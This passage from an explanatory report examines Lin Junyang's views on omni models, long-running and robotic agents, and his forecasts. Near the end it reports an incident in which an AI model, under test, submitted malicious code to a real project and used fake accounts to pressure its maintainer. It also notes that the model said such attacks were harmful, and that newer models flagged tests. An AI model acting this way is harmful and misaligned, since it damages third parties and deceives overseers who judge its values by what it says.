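A sceptic could accept all these results and still think that language matters most, with vision and speech as useful additions. The Qwen3-Omni team's findings lend some support to that view. Training on text substantially improved vision and audio, but the team saw no measurable gain in language ability from adding images or sound. This supports the doubt Lin expressed in June 2025, though the experiment covered only one model size.

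*ThinkOmni* (2026) provides more indirect support. Its method uses a text reasoning model to guide an omni model as it writes its answer. With Qwen3 as the guide, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score rose from 25.0 to 32.9 on MathVision, a harder test of visual mathematics. On OmniBench, which tests images and sound together, its score rose only from 42.1 to 43.6. The guide seems to have supplied reasoning that the omni model lacked, but to have helped much less with combining images and sound.

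Tang also gave the language-first approach some credit, at least as a description of developers' priorities. He said at the summit that most developers had been working on text intelligence, and that multimodal models, including Zhipu's, had drawn little attention. But he expects what he calls multimodal "sensory integration" to become a priority because AI will need it for long tasks on phones and computers. Much like Lin, he argues for multimodality because it would help AI do useful work.

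The experiment doesn't quite settle the question of intelligence either, because the team looked for gains on text tests. A model might learn from video how a stack of plates falls, or which way a horse is facing, without scoring higher on GPQA. If that counts as intelligence, text tests wouldn't measure it.

The claim about productivity has more direct support. In one trial, the Qwen team asked Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash to improve a small model's recognition of Sichuan dialect within 12 hours. It listened to recordings, diagnosed the errors, made 3,413 training examples and ran four rounds of experiments. The small model's character error rate fell from 25.79% to 15.30%. The agent used feedback from the same test set throughout, so the gain on new recordings may be smaller. Still, an agent that couldn't process sound probably couldn't have diagnosed those errors from the recordings.

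None of this shows that sight, hearing and reasoning have to share one model, because a text model could call a vision model when a task involves images. For speech, Lin objects that transcription misses the sounds around the words, like the knocking washing machine. The Qwen3.8-Omni team adds that when separate programs are chained together to transcribe meetings, errors in one step carry over into the next. But the team also offers its model as a sub-agent that a main agent can call, which would avoid many of these losses without putting everything in one network. That arrangement would also suit the teams of agents Lin described in March. To find out which design is better, someone would have to give the same long jobs to an omni agent working alone and to a strong text agent that can call the omni agent for help.

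### Three inputs, but two outputs

Qwen has not yet built a full omni model by Lin's standard. In June 2025 he said a model that could generate high-quality images and video would be "truly" omni, and he pointed to the images from OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of what he wanted. In January he said he would personally like "three inputs and three outputs", meaning text, vision and audio in both directions. Qwen's omni models already took in all three but produced only text and audio.

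Alibaba had image generators, the Qwen-Image series that Lin's team began in 2025, but these were separate models. He wanted to unify understanding and generation partly because he thought a model might benefit from imagination. His example was a child's geometry problem that needs an auxiliary line, an extra line that helps with the proof. A unified model could draw the line, look at the new diagram and continue reasoning from it. A text model would have to describe the line to an image generator, which might put it in the wrong place.

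That hope isn't always justified. Lin recalled an image-editing model that slightly shifted the rest of the picture when a user asked it to remove one person. His team hadn't thought of the problem until outside developers, who needed edited images to line up exactly with the originals, pointed it out. The team then made fixing it a focus of the next version. In a geometry diagram, a shift that small could make a true statement look false.

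Understanding and generating images are difficult to unify partly because they need different information. A model can recognise a cat while ignoring the position of nearly every hair, but to draw one it has to place them all. A single network would have to learn both tasks without training on either one making it worse at the other. The Qwen team separated the Thinker from the Talker because of this sort of interference.

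Lin said in January that the main text models had already reached version 3.5. Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.8-Omni both came out after he left, and both still answer only in text and speech. Qwen3.8-Omni can direct a music video by analysing the song, writing a script, planning the shots, using outside tools to make them, and checking the results against its plan. That gives it the cycle of drawing, looking and revising that Lin wanted, except that outside tools do the drawing. This may be good enough for a music video, where small errors in placement do no harm, but an auxiliary line in a proof has to be placed exactly.

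## When does he expect long-running and physical agents, and what worries him about them?

Lin has not said when he expects AGI. His talks and his March essay contain no date, and neither does coverage of his company up to December 2026. His August remark about pragmatic AGI, as reported in 凤凰网's *前千问负责人林俊旸杀回来了* (2026), didn't include one either. 凤凰网 noted in another report that the Pragmatik Labs website gave no timetable for releases.

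Two founders of Google DeepMind have been more willing than Lin to give dates for AGI. In November 2026 Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the mental work people can typically do, before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. He sets a higher bar, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. A date from Lin would be hard to compare with either estimate because he has described AGI in more than one way.

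### What he predicted in January 2026

His dated forecasts are narrower, and he made them all on the AGI-Next panel. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked whether memory would bring a breakthrough in 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, Lin thought it would take "at least a year" before memory made an AI feel like a person one knows. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* has him saying about a year, which is an estimate rather than a minimum. On ChinaTalk's wording, the earliest date is January 2027, which hasn't arrived yet.

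Li also said that agents could already work for three to five hours and do one or two days of human work, and that people expected one or two weeks' worth in 2026. Lin replied that some of this could come quite quickly that year. It is unclear what "this" refers to in ChinaTalk's version, but the Geopolitechs and Wallstreetcn versions connect it to work on a computer. Geopolitechs' version has Lin saying that such tasks "may be solved this year", which is stronger than the other translations.

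Lin has proved right about some software work. Jarred Sumner wrote in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he ported Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to another programming language in 11 days by supervising Anthropic's Claude. According to Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work, with a team in support, estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, which makes the rebuild three to seven times faster. Lin had told the summit that AI could do two months of human work in two days, about thirty times faster, though it would use a great many tokens.

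In both projects, the engineers could compare the new program with one that already worked, an advantage most office work lacks. The projects show that agents can handle some very long jobs, but not that they can handle on-screen work in general.

Lin's longest-range forecast is about agents that direct robots in laboratory experiments. He said this would become more interesting over the next three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031. The forecast is hard to prove wrong because he did not predict a number of laboratories or a discovery, and robots that ran experiments badly could still be interesting.

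When Li asked about automated AI researchers, Lin said they might not need much ability to teach themselves, because training a model could become a standard procedure. He watched colleagues do this work every day and felt that AI would soon replace them, according to Wallstreetcn, but he gave no date.

### The 20% estimate

The press paid more attention to Lin's estimate of the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. When Li asked him, Lin answered 20% and added that this was already very optimistic. ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs both translate his answer as 20%. Bloomberg reported less than 20%, according to Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026), and Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent".

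The gap between the two versions is small, but Business Today's account of the Bloomberg report also concerns a narrower event than the one Li asked about. It describes the odds that a Chinese company will leapfrog OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs, but a company could take the lead without one, through cheaper or better engineering.

Neither version of the estimate is a forecast about AGI. The estimate could be right whether an American company builds AGI in 2027 or nobody builds it for thirty years. Lin based it mainly on computing power. He thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much as China. He also thought American labs used a huge amount of theirs for next-generation research, while Qwen used most of its own just to serve customers. He saw some hope in scarcity, which forces a team to design its algorithms and hardware together.

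A story he told in the same answer may explain his caution about dates. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether AI models would still be transformers (the design behind nearly all language models) and still be multimodal in three years, the time it took to produce a new chip. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The answer to both of their questions turned out to be yes, and he regretted not pushing the designers to go ahead.

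### Why steady progress can feel sudden

Lin doubted there would be a breakthrough in memory because he thought technology develops linearly and only feels explosive to people. He said even ChatGPT looked like linear growth to those who worked on large models. A small improvement in coding ability can produce a lot of economic value, so the public sees a leap in what developers experience as a bit more work and some embarrassing bugs.

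He didn't say what quantity grows in a straight line. It could be the reliability of each step in a task. Suppose an agent must get every step right, and each step has the same chance of success.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of finishing a 50-step task | Longest task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 22% | 23 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
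| 99.5% | 78% | 138 steps |

Going from 97% to 98% adds 11 steps to the longest task, and going from 98% to 99% adds 35. The gains that look small and even to a developer watching the first column turn a useless agent into a useful one for a customer who only cares whether the job gets done. On the panel, Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave the pessimistic version of this argument, which is that errors compound when imperfect agents work in a chain.

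Growth in computing power could also produce a straight line. Li said each leading company's computing power grew about tenfold a year. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount to a model's ability, ability rises by the same amount each year. But the line stays straight only while spending keeps multiplying, so the outlook is less comfortable than Lin's remark suggests.

So he may be right about the underlying ability, but "only feels exponential" is too strong. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an American research organisation, measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It found that the length of tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months.

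Mathematics in 2026 is a sharper example. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, when the previous record for a whole year was four. AI may have improved steadily until it passed the level that many of these problems required, but a mathematician who had planned for the number of solved problems to grow linearly would still have been badly wrong.

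### What long jobs require

Lin wants agents that can work unattended from only a general instruction, which is why his roadmap gave so much weight to context length.

A rough calculation shows why he thought even a context window of several million tokens might not be enough. Suppose each step of a job takes 30 seconds and adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning and tool results. According to ChinaTalk, Kimi K2, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot, could make two to three hundred tool calls in a row. At this rate, 300 calls would produce 600,000 tokens. A window of one million tokens would fill in a little over four hours, and one of ten million in about 42. An agent that worked for two weeks without a break would produce about 80 million.

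Longer windows also take a lot of computation. An ordinary transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Linear attention replaces most of the record of earlier tokens with a running summary of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to length, but the summary may lose details. Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin told the summit that his company's version was six to ten times faster and, for the first time, beat full attention on long tasks. Lin said Qwen had also chosen linear attention for its next generation.

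The size of a model's context window is a poor measure of progress, because the model may not use the extra text well. Lin complained on the panel that a long conversation with an AI just lengthens the context and makes the model less intelligent. This is consistent with his roadmap of June 2025, when he wanted to get one million tokens working properly before moving on to ten million. Yang Qiang recalled an experiment from the early 1990s in which he found that remembering too much could interfere with reasoning, and he suggested that models might need something like sleep to clear out the noise.

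A good memory would select what matters. Lin was unimpressed by his own team's attempt, which recalled past events and called him by name but didn't seem any smarter. He wanted something closer to an old friend who understands without a full explanation, but he admitted that he didn't know how to measure that. When he worked on shopping recommendations, clicks and purchases showed whether the system understood a customer. There is no equivalent measure for an assistant that helps with every part of a person's life. His forecast about memory will therefore be difficult to check even after January 2027, because two users could disagree about whether it had come true.

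Finally, he thinks a long-running agent has to improve as it works. An agent that spends its first day learning how a company files invoices shouldn't have to relearn it on the second. Developers could train the lesson into the model's parameters, or the agent could write it down and read it later. Lin regarded the choice as open. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought a limited form of this learning already existed, and pointed to Cursor, a coding tool whose makers retrained their models on users' data every few hours. But that retraining improves the product for everyone between sessions, which is easier than getting one agent to learn reliably from a job it is still doing.

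### From writing code to moving an arm

Lin's example of a long-running agent was one that does laboratory work for drug development. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, can suggest where to look, but someone still has to run the experiments, and Lin said companies hired a lot of outside labour to do this. An agent that directed robots could run an experiment, read the result and choose the next one itself.

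A mathematical result from 2026 suggests that he undervalued long-running work on computers. According to Live Science, about 10,000 OpenAI agents spent 88 hours finding their solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They needed no laboratory, because a computer could check the proof. Lin's argument is much stronger for chemistry and medicine, where computation cannot replace testing what a substance does in a living body.

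He had begun preparing for physical agents before the summit. On 8 October 2025 he posted on X about Qwen's robotics team, as Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025) confirmed. He wrote that multimodal models were turning into agents that used tools and memory, and that these "should definitely step from the virtual world to the physical world", according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen chief reveals new robotics and embodied AI team* (2025).

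He thought language models could lead there because coding and robot control had something basic in common. Whether a team builds a coding model or a vision-language-action model (VLA), he said at the summit, "you're still converting language into an embodied model". The phrase is obscure, but the engineering is fairly simple. A VLA takes in camera images and an instruction such as "pour the tea", and produces movements. One method, used in Google DeepMind's 2023 RT-2 model, is to write the movements as tokens. If a robot's hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, the developer can divide that range into 256 positions about 0.4 millimetres apart and give each a token. A few more tokens set the height, the angle and the grip. The model then predicts the next movement much as it would the next word, and a new camera image shows it the result.

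The two kinds of work differ most in how easily an agent can practice. A coding agent can restore a file it has ruined, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A robot can't undo pouring tea, and if each attempt takes 30 seconds, 500 attempts on one robot take more than four hours, not counting the time someone spends refilling the pot. Simulation can speed this up, but the agent may learn to exploit errors in the simulator. Lin also saw a shortage of suitable video. Most footage online shows people from the outside, whereas a robot sees its own hands at work, and he suggested that smart glasses might supply more footage from that view.

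Two tests from November 2026 give some idea of how far his approach has come. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is the more direct test of Lin's idea, because OpenAI built the model for general use rather than to control robots, and the result supports him surprisingly well. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a humanoid running the company's specialised robot models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

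The tests used different tasks, one of them in simulation, so the 35-point difference can't show how much specialised training adds. A 96% success rate is also further from independence than it sounds, because a robot that couldn't recover from mistakes would finish a job of twenty such operations in a row only 44% of the time. Lin wants agents to learn to recover from mistakes, and a laboratory robot would need to do so often. Neither test involved running an experiment, so the results don't settle his forecast for 2029 to 2031.

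In June 2026, three months after Lin left, Alibaba launched its first suite of AI models for robots, according to Chen's *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models*. Gasgoo's *Alibaba Launches Qwen-Robot Series Embodied AI Large Models* reports that one of the three main models, Qwen-RobotManip, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Lin's new lab wants its physical agents to handle real tasks that last from tens of minutes to several hours or longer.

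### An agent that starts by itself

Lin raised the subject of safety when Li asked him about the next paradigm in AI. Part of his answer was that models should take more initiative. At present a person has to start them with a request. He wondered whether the environment could do it instead, so that the model noticed something and decided for itself what to do. For example, an agent that looked after a company's servers might see that a disk was nearly full and delete old files before anyone asked. This would be convenient, but the agent might delete the only copy of the company's accounts.

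He added that this created a new danger. He worried less about what an AI might say than about it doing something it shouldn't, and imagined one that thought of throwing a bomb into a conference hall. In Geopolitechs' translation, he compared the developer's job to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. He still considered initiative a critical next step.

That is nearly all he said. He didn't explain how a developer would instil the values, who would choose them, or which actions an agent should never take without permission. He wrote in more detail about reward hacking in his March essay, but an agent could avoid every shortcut in training and still do harm on its own initiative. The comparison with a child is also incomplete, because a child is too weak to do much damage for years, while a developer may give a new agent access to the internet on its first day.

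An incident in July 2026 shows how his worry can play out. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and turned off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

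Lin's distinction between saying and doing applies to this case. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A developer who checked the model's values by asking about them might have found no problem.

The incident also suggests that Lin put the danger too far in the future. The institute had set this agent to work, so it hadn't started by itself. It needed only a task, internet access and enough freedom to choose its own methods, and the delegated agents Lin wants would have all three. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.
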